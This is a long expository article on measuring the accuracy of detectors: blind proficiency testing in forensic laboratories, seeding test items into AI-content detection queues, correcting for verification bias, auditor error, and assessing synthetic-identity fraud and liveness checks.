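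When a result surprised the Quality Division, the error was in the test. An analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, but the staff had contaminated it while preparing it. The programme also found errors outside the analysis. A supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work on a drug package, and the laboratory then added a third check.

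A later paper, *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022), reports the firearms section's results up to June 2021. In 51 cases, examiners made 570 determinations, and nobody wrongly matched two items or wrongly excluded a match. The researchers set aside 12 determinations because they could not tell what the true answer was. Some bullets had never been marked, and the ink had rubbed off others.

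| True answer | Determinations | Correct | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 | 119 (31%) |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 | 106 (74%) |
| Unsuitable for comparison | 29 | 29 | 0 |

Neuman and colleagues report that 225 of 558 determinations (40.3%) were inconclusive. Among the 529 with a definite answer to find, the rate was 42.5%. The laboratory counts an inconclusive result as satisfactory when the marks were too poor to decide.

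The examiners gave no wrong answers, but they faced only 143 comparisons between items from different guns, so the upper bound on their false positive rate is about 2.1%. Counting only the 37 conclusive answers raises the bound to 7.8%. Both bounds are probably too low, because the comparisons came from at most 51 cases and a case could contain many of them. Even the 2.1% bound is almost the same as the 2.2% that PCAST calculated for the Ames Laboratory's study, in which examiners made 22 false matches.

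Two examiners also had to agree on every result, usually after the second had seen the first one's conclusion, so the figures describe the laboratory's procedure, not individual examiners. The inconclusive rate does not apply to casework, because the laboratory deliberately made hard cases to find the limits of its methods. It used Glock pistols, which mark bullets poorly, and pairs of guns of the same type.

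Blind fingerprint tests can reveal failures in the database search that a black-box study would miss because it gives examiners pairs of prints to compare. *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021), a summary from the US forensic statistics centre CSAFE, covers 376 prints in 144 mock cases. Examiners made no false matches, and when the search returned the right person as a candidate, they overlooked that person only twice. But for 41% of the prints they reported no match although the right person was in the database, mostly because the search had not offered that person. The search was the weakest part of the system, with the correct source among the top ten candidates for only 41.7% of the prints that examiners searched.

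### What examiners do when they spot a test

Examiners recognised some of the Houston tests, which made it possible to compare those who knew they were being tested with those who did not. The psychologist Nicholas Scurich made this comparison with Peter Stout, the head of the laboratory, and colleagues in *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025). According to Undark, the paper found that 3 of the 11 firearms examiners recognised mock cases, and those who did were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive".

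If the effect is general, open tests understate false matches, because a nervous examiner can avoid an error by declining to decide. Scurich and colleagues point to a similar gap between a 2022 survey, in which examiners suggested that about 20% of their routine cases were inconclusive, and studies, in which the rate has exceeded 50%. Itiel Dror, the neuroscientist who helped start the dispute over inconclusives, wrote in a letter to the journal that the Houston data refute the black-box studies done so far.

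Data on three people are too limited to support that claim. Nobody chose at random which examiners would recognise a test, and the tests they recognised may have differed from the others. Examiners' rates also varied for other reasons. In the 2022 data, the share of inconclusives among lead examiners with at least 50 comparisons ranged from 13% to 81%, mainly because some examiners received far more bullets, which are harder to judge than cartridge cases. Another possible explanation for the gap between the survey and the studies is that the studies contain harder items. Houston's examiners gave inconclusive answers to about two-fifths of comparisons in a programme where most of them did not know they were being tested.

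Max Guyll, who led one of the black-box studies, told Undark that several problems prevent drawing firm conclusions from the data. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist whose testimony the paper quoted, said the quotation lacked important context. Weller also objected to comparing one laboratory's quality checks with national studies. Stout acknowledged that the pool was small and that the results might not apply to the roughly 900 firearms examiners in the country. The journal's editor said the journal had opened an investigation in response to concerns about the paper. Undark reported this in March 2026, and the journal does not appear to have announced an outcome since.

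The paper is therefore weak evidence for the size of the effect. The older drug and blood-lead comparisons are better evidence that an effect exists, though they involve chemical tests rather than judging marks by eye.

### Why few laboratories test blind

In 2016 PCAST hoped that large laboratories would widely adopt blind tests within five years, but thought it too early to require them. More than 20% of forensic laboratories reported blind tests in 2002, twice the share in 2009 and 2014. In 2014, 39% of federal laboratories reported them, compared with 5% to 8% of state, county and city laboratories.

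Mejia and colleagues describe obstacles raised at a 2018 meeting with managers from seven laboratory systems. The most obvious is making the cases realistic. Examiners know which drugs turn up in which neighbourhoods and which officers only make large seizures, so the invented paperwork has to be as convincing as the evidence. A laboratory also needs an outside agency to submit the cases. Houston's laboratory had one main police force to persuade, while the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, serves more than 100 agencies. Where officers and examiners are friends, an officer might let slip that a request is special.

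Blind tests add to a laboratory's costs because accreditation still requires open ones. Houston's supplies for blind tests cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for blood samples, compared with about $28,000 for open tests. That excludes labour, and Hundl and colleagues think a programme needs at least two full-time people. Mejia and colleagues suggest that laboratories form a consortium to share materials and lessons.

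Other obstacles are cultural. Managers at the meeting mentioned a myth of 100% accuracy and fear of the consequences of failing. Laboratories also have to make sure that nobody releases a mock result as a real one. Hidden tests are one of the few checks that can catch an analyst who fabricates results, since such a person would do a declared test carefully.

### Seeding a detector's queue

A platform, publisher or lender could hide test items among the material its AI detector screens. It would make or commission items of known origin, submit them through the usual channel, record the detector's results, and withdraw the items before anyone published them or acted on them. The nearest precedent is workplace drug testing, where US federal guidelines require participating laboratories to conduct blind tests.

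Seeding, or hiding test cases in routine work, is useful because it tests the whole system and not only the detector. A detector should give the same file the same score in a benchmark and in a live queue, but files often change before they reach it. A platform may compress a video before checking it, and a publisher's software may cut off a manuscript after a certain number of words. Someone may also have changed the detector's threshold and forgotten about it.

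Human reviewers also decide what happens to flagged items. Suppose a platform plants 200 fake videos, the detector flags 180, and reviewers uphold 126 of the flags. The detector's sensitivity to these fakes is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 85% to 93%. The platform as a whole stops only 63% of them, which a benchmark of the detector alone would not measure.

Reviewers, unlike software, may notice that they are being tested. A batch of uploads from new accounts with no history would reveal the test, as neat handwriting did in Houston, and so would a sudden rise in fakes. In a queue of 100,000 items that already contains 500 fakes, meeting Houston's 5% target with fakes alone would add 5,000 and multiply the number of fakes by eleven. Adding 200 test fakes would raise the prevalence only from 0.5% to 0.7%.

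Seeding can also measure how far reviewers defer to the detector. The operator would give reviewers items known to be genuine, attach a false flag to each, and count how many they clear. Scurich and Albright cite the only empirical study of second opinions in firearms work, which used European casework and found that the odds of disagreement were five times as high when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. A reviewer who sees a detector's score beside a video is like the examiner who did know. Telling reviewers beforehand that tests will come, but not when, would be fairer and apparently did no harm in Houston.

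If an operator sends its seeds from a separate test account, or all in one afternoon, the vendor can recognise them and could treat them differently. Even without intending to cheat, a vendor that keeps customers' submissions and trains on them will produce a next version that does better on any item the operator reuses. The operator should therefore send seeds through its ordinary account, spread them out and use each item once. To check whether the vendor trains on submissions, it could deliberately resubmit a few old items. If the detector catches many more of those than of fresh items of the same kind, the vendor has probably trained on them.

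Seeding is a poor way to measure the false positive rate. Showing that the rate is very low takes thousands of genuine items, and the detector may have trained on old ones. A publisher could pay people to write in a supervised room without a computer, but few would pay for thousands of such texts, and commissioned work may not resemble what authors normally submit.

The main limit on measuring sensitivity this way is that the operator can seed only the kinds of fake it can make. In Houston, the bullets that staff fired into a water tank came out too clean, and Stout told Undark that the Quality Division was still working out how to make bullets look as if they had passed through a person and hit a wall. Likewise, a publisher that seeded only essays generated from simple prompts would have missed Pangram's weakness on rewritten abstracts, which Nakajima and Mizuno found.

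Suppose the operator can imitate a share c of the fakes in its queue and the detector catches a share s of these imitations. Nothing is known about the rest, so the overall sensitivity lies between

c × s and c × s + (1 − c).

If the seeded items represent 70% of real fakes (c) and the detector catches 90% of the seeded items (s), its sensitivity to real fakes is between 63% and 93%, even with enough seeded items to eliminate sampling error in s. In practice c is also a guess, because nobody can describe the fakes that have never been caught.

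Houston's drug test cases became more convincing when the police handed over real street drugs that they were about to destroy. A platform can likewise reuse fakes that it has already confirmed, but a test built from them will overstate sensitivity because of verification bias. Paying skilled people for every fake that gets through would instead give a sample harder than the average upload. An operator that uses both should report the results separately, since a combined figure would depend on how many of each it seeded.

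Seeding works better as an alarm, because a small sample is enough to reveal a large drop in the detection rate. An operator could seed 40 fresh texts from each new model in its first week. A detector that normally catches 95% would flag about 38 of them. If its rate fell to the 26.6% that Nakajima and Mizuno measured when GPT-5 was new to their detectors, it would flag about 11.

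## Checking a random sample of real decisions

Seeding leaves out the fakes that an operator can't imitate. To measure how well the detector catches those, the operator has to sample items that people actually submitted and find out whether each one is fake. Medical researchers face the same task when they estimate how many cases a screening test misses, and they worked out most of the statistics.

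### Drawing the sample and finding the truth

The operator chooses a period in which the detector's version and threshold did not change. It lists every item from that period with its verdict, score and any other recorded details, such as the length of the text or the age of the account. It then draws one random sample from the flagged items and another from the unflagged ones. Auditors determine the true answer for each sampled item. Since the operator knows how many items each group contains, it can scale the results up to all items from the period.

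Establishing the truth takes the most work. For text, auditors can ask for drafts and then interview the author. *AI Detection with Turnitin*, from Wageningen University in the Netherlands, advises teachers to check when earlier versions were created and modified and, if suspicions remain, to examine the student orally without access to AI. For a photograph, auditors can ask for the camera's original file. Asking people whether they used AI is easier but nearly useless. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), researchers at Peking University found that only 76 of more than 75,000 papers disclosed using AI writing tools, and that only about one in 40 of the papers they suspected of using them did so.

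### Checking only the flagged items

Most organisations that check verdicts check only the flags. Wiki Education, a non-profit that brings new editors to Wikipedia, ran 3,078 articles from its programmes through Pangram in 2025, and Pangram flagged 178. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that about half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month reviewing those 178. They were checking whether the cited sources supported the text, not who wrote it, and in more than two-thirds of the articles the sources did not support it. Nobody gave the other 2,900 articles the same review. Wiki Education says in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) that it has "no good way of assessing its false negatives".

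Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 articles through Pangram, which labelled 9.1% of them as partly or fully AI-generated. They examined 200 of the flagged articles by hand to see whether the newspaper disclosed any AI use, and found disclosures in only 7. This check measured disclosure and can't show whether the flags were correct.

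Even a formal investigation of a flag may not establish what happened. Australian Catholic University dismissed about a quarter of its 2024 misconduct referrals after investigation, according to RNZ (2025). But it immediately dismissed every case in which Turnitin's AI detector was the only evidence, so a dismissal could mean that the student was innocent or that the university had no other evidence.

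Suppose, though, that an operator can investigate perfectly. Its queue has 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are synthetic. The detector flags 700 of these and wrongly flags 990 genuine items. The operator investigates all 1,690 flags and correctly concludes that 41% are right. But like the lender that investigated only its flagged applications, it would estimate the sensitivity at 100%, when it is really 70%. If it also leaves the unchecked items out of the calculation, it would estimate the false positive rate at 100% too, because the only items it knows to be genuine are ones the detector flagged.

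Medical researchers made this mistake for years. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them, and another review that found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It needs at least some checks of unflagged items. Let F be the number of flagged items and U the number of unflagged ones. Let a be the share of checked flagged items that prove to be synthetic, and b the same share for checked unflagged items. Then

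corrected sensitivity = (F × a) ÷ (F × a + U × b).

The top line estimates how many synthetic items the detector caught, and U × b estimates how many it missed. Replacing a with 1 − a and b with 1 − b gives the corrected false positive rate.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through an invented cancer screening programme with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 prove to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 have cancer. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and wrongly flagged 25 of 60 healthy people, or 42%. Applying the cancer rate in each biopsied group to everyone with the same scan result gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the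 normal ones. The corrected sensitivity is 57% and the false positive rate is 9%, so the scan misses far more cancers and raises far fewer false alarms than the biopsied patients alone suggested.

The correction is valid only if the choice of which items to check was based on the verdict alone. The checked unflagged items must be typical of all unflagged items. Suppose the operator with 100,000 items checks 400 unflagged ones because readers complained about them, and 40 are synthetic. The formula would wrongly apply this 10% rate to all 98,310 unflagged items and estimate the sensitivity at 7%.

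If checking also depended on something the operator recorded, such as the age of the account, the operator can do the calculation separately for new and old accounts and add up the estimated numbers of items. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method in this way to patients whose biopsy depended on the results of several screening tests. This doesn't work if checking depended on a reader's hunch that nobody wrote down. The share of flags that are right can also be biased, because, as *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains, it stays unbiased only when the test result alone decides who gets checked.

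Complaints are a common source of such samples. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports on 58 peer reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 that submitting authors had accused of being AI-generated. Pangram labelled 86.2% of them fully AI-generated and 3.4% fully human-written. The 86.2% is not a measure of Pangram's sensitivity, because the accusations were unproven, authors complain about the most blatant reviews, and some may have run a detector before complaining.

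### Four hundred checks

A random draw meets the condition by design, but it contains few fakes when fakes are rare. The operator's 98,310 unflagged items contain 300 fakes, or about one in 328. If the auditors check 400 of these items at random, they should find 1.2 fakes on average. The table shows what they may find, assuming they have also checked every flagged item.

| Fakes found in 400 checks | Chance | Estimated fakes missed | Estimated sensitivity |
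|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 246 | 74% |
| 2 | 22% | 492 | 59% |
| 3 | 9% | 737 | 49% |
| 4 or more | 4% | 983 or more | 42% or less |

The true sensitivity is 70%, but finding one fake more or less moves the estimate by 10 to 26 points. Finding none is the most misleading result because it gives an estimate of 100%. By the formula PCAST used, finding no fakes in 400 checks is compatible with up to 0.75% of unflagged items being fake, or about 730 missed fakes, so the operator could claim only that the sensitivity is at least 49%. The auditors would have to check some 8,200 unflagged items to find about 25 fakes, which would narrow the 95% range to roughly 62% to 80%.

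Cronin and Vickers show that this happens in published research. A 2004 study of a self-administered test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. If doctors had found a single cancer among the women who tested negative, the figure would have been 70%. In simulations of a 5,000-person screening study that verified 10% of participants, the corrected AUC averaged about 0.75, the true value, but ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 patients, all verified, would have been about as precise. Confidence intervals made by resampling the data, a common approach, contained the true value only 77% of the time instead of the intended 95%. This is because resampling can't produce missed cases that were never in the data.

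The false positive rate is much easier to measure. Checking a random 200 of the 1,690 flagged items would show that about 59% are wrong, give or take 7 points. That is about 875 to 1,105 false flags among roughly 99,000 genuine items, so the false positive rate is between 0.9% and 1.1%. The unflagged items barely affect this estimate, because nearly all of them are genuine whatever the sensitivity is. An audit is therefore a better way than seeding to measure the false positive rate, and an operator with a small budget should start with the flags.

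Audits also measure sensitivity better when fakes are common and the queue is small. If Wiki Education had spent a second month checking 178 random articles from the 2,900 that Pangram hadn't flagged, and found no AI-written ones, at most about 48 of the 2,900 would have been AI-written. If the 178 articles Pangram did flag were all AI-written, its sensitivity would have been at least 79%. But the staff would have had to find evidence of authorship, which is harder than checking citations.

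People who don't answer the auditors can ruin the estimate. Suppose 60 of the 400 authors never send their drafts, and the auditors find one fake among the other 340. Ignoring the 60 gives a sensitivity of 71%. If three of them had used AI, it would be 42%. Those with something to hide have the most reason not to reply, so the operator should publish both figures. (A lender has a similar gap for applicants it turned away, who never get the chance to repay or default.)

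### Sampling by score

Purely random checks spend most of the budget on items that are nowhere near the threshold. Suppose that the 10,000 unflagged items with the highest scores contain 270 of the 300 missed fakes, and the other 88,310 contain 30. The operator draws 200 items from each group. Each checked item in the high-scoring group then stands for 50 items, and each one in the low-scoring group for about 442, so

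estimated fakes missed = 50 × fakes found among high scorers + 442 × fakes found among low scorers.

Auditors will usually find between three and eight fakes among the high scorers and none among the low scorers. In about three audits out of four, the estimated sensitivity will therefore be between 64% and 82%. With 400 purely random checks, only 36% of audits would give an estimate in that range, and the operator would need about 1,100 such checks to estimate the missed fakes as precisely.

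The drawback is that the estimate is occasionally far off. In 93% of audits, the auditors find no fakes among the low scorers, and the estimate comes out slightly too favourable. In the other 7%, a single fake found there adds 442 to the estimated number of missed fakes and lowers a typical estimate from 72% to 50%. But an operator that stopped checking low scorers would never discover a new kind of fake that the detector confidently calls human. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) warns of this failure when a program systematically gives low scores to one kind of positive item, and recommends guaranteeing every item a minimum chance of selection. Pangram made this kind of error in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, where it called 80% of the abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer fully human.

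Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, simulated such audits on data whose true labels they knew. One classifier made errors on 0.44% of 342,035 items. With 500 checks, dividing the items into groups and using scores to sample some items more heavily cut the mean squared error of the estimated error rate to less than a sixth of that from random sampling. The gain was smaller where scores predicted errors less well. On a credit-default dataset, the mean squared error fell by only about 30%, and on a small breast cancer dataset, sampling by score without groups did slightly worse than random sampling.

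*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a task closer to detection, in which a language model picks out the 7% of paragraphs that are about wages. Its developers checked 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands and reweighted the results, which reduced the spread of their sensitivity estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

### Combining a few checks with many predictions

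An operator can also make some use of the items it didn't check. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which combines a small checked sample with predictions for a much larger unchecked one. To estimate prevalence, for example, the operator codes a synthetic item as 1 and a genuine one as 0, does the same for the verdicts, and computes

estimate = λ × (average prediction on unchecked items) + average of (truth − λ × prediction) on checked items.

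The second average measures how far off the predictions are and corrects for it. λ sets the weight of the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the predictions are biased, and that with a good choice of λ it is at least as precise as an estimate from the checks alone.

In the queue of 100,000, the best λ is about 0.41, which saves a modest 28% of the checks the operator would need if it ignored the detector. With λ at 1, the operator would need about 30% more checks than without the detector, because false flags outnumber true ones and add noise. When the unchecked pool is very large, the fraction of checks saved at the best λ equals the square of the correlation between prediction and truth. Rare fakes and false flags lower that correlation, which limits the saving.

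*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to sensitivity, the false positive rate and AUC, and proves that in large samples the variance is never higher than with checks alone. That result can't be relied on in an audit that finds only one missed fake. The predictions also have to come from something other than the verdict under test. If a detector's own verdicts stand in for the truth, its sensitivity is 100% in every sample, which adds no information. A second detector could supply the predictions, but it helps only if it catches some of the fakes the first one misses.

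In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) model how several classifiers' scores are distributed in each true class, then use that model to infer the missing labels. With 20 to 100 checked items and 1,000 unchecked ones, their performance estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the checked items alone, on tasks that included spotting toxic comments. The result depends on the model being roughly right. If one item in 100 is fake, 100 random checks would include about one fake to help fit the model. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) choose which predictors to run on each item and send more of the costly checks to items whose predictions are least certain.

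Operators using these methods may check too few decisions. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that people who plan studies often treat predictions as if they were true labels, and so choose samples that are too small.

### When the auditor makes mistakes

Drafts and interviews are slow, so many operators would rather have someone read the item and judge it. Most people are bad at this. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. In 17 of them the researchers doubted that people did better than chance, and accuracy in these ranged from 28% to 67%. Voices were the easiest to judge and text the hardest, with only 2 of 24 estimates for text clearly above 50%. That count is a little low because Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size. Two experienced raters of application essays identified the AI-written ones with 97%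 and 99% accuracy, but with a sample size of two, no result could have counted as clearly above chance.

In one study in the review, people identified a chatbot 85% of the time when they knew beforehand that their partner might be one, and 52% of the time when they didn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook GPT-4o's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation.

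Some readers detect AI text much better than others. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to judge 300 articles, half of them written by language models. On the first 60, four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. Five people who often used chatbots for writing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%. A majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, and it remained accurate on AI text that had been paraphrased or "humanized" to evade detection.

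Even these experts make too many mistakes for the operator to treat their answers as the truth. Suppose one of them, with the average error rates from the first 60 articles, reads the 400 unflagged items. The reader would call about 14 of them AI-written, and 13 of those would be human-written. If the same reader also judged the flagged items, the audit would estimate the detector's sensitivity at 16% instead of 70%. The estimate is so far off because the reader's false positive rate is more than ten times the share of AI-written items among the unflagged ones.

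A panel does better, but it is hard to show that it does well enough. The five experts' majority vote was wrong on none of the 150 human articles, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 2%, or eight false alarms in 400 checks. At the rates Russell and colleagues paid, a panel of five would cost about $5,800 for 400 articles. It would probably be better to have one good reader pick out the 14 or so suspicious articles and then ask only their authors for drafts. The remaining error would come from fakes the reader missed. Some statistical models treat every reference as imperfect, but these models need further assumptions.

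Readers overlook fakes for some of the same reasons detectors do. The experts relied heavily on words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial", and a fake that avoids these words may get past both readers and detectors. If the auditors recognise only half of the 300 fakes that the detector missed, and make no other mistakes, the detector's estimated sensitivity rises from 70% to 82%. Readers' skills also go out of date. One of the five experts caught at least 87% of the articles in the first three rounds, but only 17% when the researchers switched to o1-pro, a newer model, and none after they humanized its output. All the models in that test date from 2024.

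Letting auditors see the detector's score does similar damage. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes automation bias, the tendency to trust automated outputs too much, and an experiment in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated, even when the labels were false. If auditors went along with the detector in half of the cases where it is wrong, they would find only 150 of the 300 missed fakes and wrongly confirm 495 of the 990 false flags. The estimated sensitivity would be 89% when the true figure is 70%, the estimated share of flags that are correct would be 71% instead of 41%, and the estimated false positive rate would be 0.5% instead of 1%.

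Even when scores are hidden, auditors can guess the detector's verdicts if flagged and unflagged items arrive in separate batches. Someone outside the audit team should shuffle the items together, keep the list of verdicts and sampling weights, and match it to the auditors' answers only after they have submitted all of them.

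## Measuring detectors of synthetic identities

It is harder to check whether a loan applicant exists than whether a person wrote an essay, because an auditor can ask the essay's author for drafts. Lenders usually find out late or never whether an applicant is real. The term "synthetic identity" also has two meanings, and a detector can be accurate for one and useless for the other.

### Invented borrowers and generated faces

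Banks mostly use "synthetic identity" to mean an invented borrower. In April 2021 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, recommended a definition of synthetic identity fraud. ICBA's *Fed issues synthetic identity fraud definition* (2021), a notice from a trade association of community banks, describes this fraud as combining personal details to invent a person or an organisation, to dishonestly gain money or some other benefit. According to the Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined*, a group of 12 fraud experts developed the definition because firms used different ones and so categorised and reported cases inconsistently. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Definition* separates primary elements, such as a name, a date of birth and a Social Security number, from supplemental ones, such as an address, a phone number or a device, which can support an identity but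 can't establish one.

"Synthetic identity" can also mean an account or applicant with an AI-generated face, voice or persona. The two meanings overlap only partly. A fraudster can invent a borrower and then show the camera their own face beside a forged driving licence. Software that checks for a live person will correctly pass this applicant. Conversely, a thief may attach a generated face to a real person's stolen details.

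The Federal Reserve's definition also includes a motive, which checking records cannot reveal. If someone invents an identity, borrows under it and repays every loan, the lender has no reason to investigate. Fraud records may not show whether AI was used. In its list of threats to identity checks, NIST treats AI as a tool that attackers may use in several kinds of attack, not as a separate type of threat.

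### How a lender learns that it missed one

ABA Banking Journal's *Fed White Paper Examines Synthetic ID Fraud* (2019) explains that a credit application is enough to start a credit file on a person who does not exist. The fraudster then opens an account, uses it normally for months or years while the lender raises the limit, borrows as much as possible and disappears. The lender sees only missed payments and eventually writes off the debt. *Miscategorization of synthetic identity fraud*, by FiVerity, a company that sells fraud detection, notes that such a loan can look like bankruptcy, hardship or a real customer's poor money management. The loan is labeled as fraud only if someone investigates whether the borrower was real.

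The delay makes detectors look better than they are. In the earlier example, a lender received 100,000 applications, and its detector flagged 450 of the 500 synthetic ones. The other 50 received accounts. Suppose the lender has confirmed that the 450 were synthetic, and that 10 of the 50 accounts have defaulted after one year, 25 in total after two and 40 after three, with the last 10 still paying.

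| Time since the applications | Missed synthetic accounts in default | Apparent sensitivity if the lender investigates every default | Apparent sensitivity if it investigates one in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 98% | 99% |
| 2 years | 25 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 years | 40 | 92% | 98% |

The true figure is 90%. If the lender replaces its detector with an equally good one, the new version will seem better in its first year than the old one does in its third. The lender should compare versions only on applications of the same age.

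Investigations cost money, so a lender may prefer a rule, such as counting a default as fraud when nobody can reach the borrower. Suppose 3,000 genuine borrowers also default and 5% of them can't be reached because they have moved, died or stopped answering the phone. If 30 of the 40 synthetic defaulters are also unreachable, the rule labels 180 accounts as synthetic, but only 30 of them are. The apparent sensitivity falls to 71%. The choice of rule can raise or lower the estimate, and a vendor and a lender using different rules can report very different rates for the same detector.

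If the lender refuses all 1,445 applicants whom the detector flagged, later outcomes can't show how many were real. The lender could accept a random 100 of them with a very low credit limit and wait. With 31% of flags correct, about 31 of the 100 would be synthetic, which would place the true share between roughly 23% and 41%. But a fraudster with a $300 limit has good reason to keep paying until the limit rises. US banks must also be able to form a reasonable belief that they know who a customer is, which rules out accepting applicants they suspect don't exist.

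Inviting a random sample of flagged applicants to prove who they are would be more practical. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) already recommend offering a trained person's help to people who fail an automated fraud check. If 40 of 100 invited applicants turn up with good documents, at least about 40% of the flags were wrong. The true share could be higher because the other 60 are a mixture of fraudsters and honest people who went to another bank.

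### What the loss totals rest on

Published totals for synthetic identity fraud vary widely. Thomson Reuters' *Synthetic identity fraud definition* puts the cost to US lenders at up to $6 billion and the fraud's share of charge-offs (debts a lender has written off) at 10% to 15% in a typical portfolio of unsecured loans. FiVerity cites a figure of $20 billion a year from a Federal Reserve project.

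None of these figures seems to rest on a count of cases. As far as one can trace them, they come from estimates by consultants and vendors. The $6 billion figure, for 2016, comes from Auriemma Group, the 10% to 15% from McKinsey, and the $20 billion probably from FiVerity itself. If so, FiVerity is citing the Federal Reserve's project for a $20 billion figure that the project took from FiVerity, and the central bank's name adds no evidence.

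Because lenders have not labelled the losses caused by synthetic identities, an estimate of those losses has to multiply total charge-offs by the share due to synthetic identities. Banks report total charge-offs, but the share is either a judgment or an extrapolation from a few lenders' files. Any error in the share causes a proportional error in the estimated loss, so raising the share from 10% to 15% raises the estimate by half.

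FiVerity's page adds that many experts consider $20 billion too low, because lenders often record synthetic fraud as credit losses. This objection applies to a total made by adding up the cases lenders recognised, but not to one made by applying a percentage to all charge-offs, which already include the misrecorded losses.

A lender could replace the assumed share with a measured one by drawing 400 of its charged-off accounts at random and checking whether each borrower existed. If 48 did not, the share would be 12%, with a 95% range of about 9% to 16%. The lender would also need to weight the accounts by the money owed, since a fraudster who borrows to the limit probably leaves a bigger debt than the average defaulter. A national total would require the same check at several kinds of lenders, all using one definition. The Federal Reserve expected its definition to improve measurement, but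 lenders would still have to sample and check their accounts.

### Matching against official records

Lenders can get some evidence before a borrower defaults. With the applicant's consent, they can ask the US Social Security Administration whether a name, date of birth and Social Security number match its records. This check should expose a common kind of synthetic identity, which combines a made-up name with a real number, often a child's.

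The match makes mistakes in both directions. A genuine applicant can fail it if they changed their name when they married, if they mistyped a date, or if the agency's record is wrong. An applicant who uses all of a real person's details will pass it, even if their face is not that person's. NIST's guidelines also require identity services to check death records, partly to help catch synthetic identities, but there will be no death record for an invented person whose number belongs to a living child.

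These errors can distort a lender's estimate of a detector's accuracy if the lender treats the match as the truth. Suppose the match returns a mismatch for 95% of the 500 synthetic applicants and 1% of the 99,500 genuine ones, which gives 475 correct mismatches and 995 wrong ones. If the detector's errors are unrelated to the match's errors, the detector flags about 437 of these 1,470 people, and the lender would estimate its sensitivity at 30% when it is 90%. To find out how often genuine people fail the match, the lender could run it on long-standing customers whom its staff have met in person, although these customers may have changed their names more often than new applicants.

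The opposite mistake, overstating a detector's accuracy, is at least as likely. If the detector already uses the Social Security match as an input, it will tend to flag whoever fails the match, rightly or wrongly, and its sensitivity measured against that match will approach 100%. NIST also suggests checking against shared databases of past fraud, but a detector that consults such a database will appear highly accurate when tested against labels from it.

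NIST asks for better labels. It requires identity services to monitor how well their fraud checks perform, and says the organisations that rely on these services should report back how fraud investigations ended, "including both positive and negative results". Negative results are scarcer, and they identify genuine people the service wrongly suspected.

### Laboratory tests of remote identity checks

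Many lenders and public agencies ask applicants to photograph an identity document and take a selfie. Software then judges whether the document is genuine, whether the two faces match, and whether the selfie shows a live person rather than a printout, screen or mask. Testers can stage these attempts themselves, so they know the correct answer for each one.

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers the liveness check and uses two error rates, which Veridas' *Face Biometry Performance report* defines. APCER is the share of attacks that the software accepts as genuine, which corresponds to the false negative rate. BPCER is the share of genuine attempts that it classifies as attacks, or the false positive rate. The standard calls for a separate APCER for each type of attack, so an average can't obscure the failure of a product that stops every printed photograph but no masks.

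The latest US government results come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran at a test facility in Maryland. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports on 18 liveness systems. Twelve were passive systems, which analyse an image after the camera has taken it, and six were active systems, which ask the user to do something, such as blink or move their head. Eight of the passive systems met the department's threshold for wrongly rejecting genuine people, but only one met its threshold for detecting attacks. Three of the active systems met the threshold for attacks, and two met the threshold for genuine people.

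| System | Type | Attacks accepted | Genuine people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | passive | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security | active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| "PAD-A 2", apparently Identy.io | active | 0% | about 6% |

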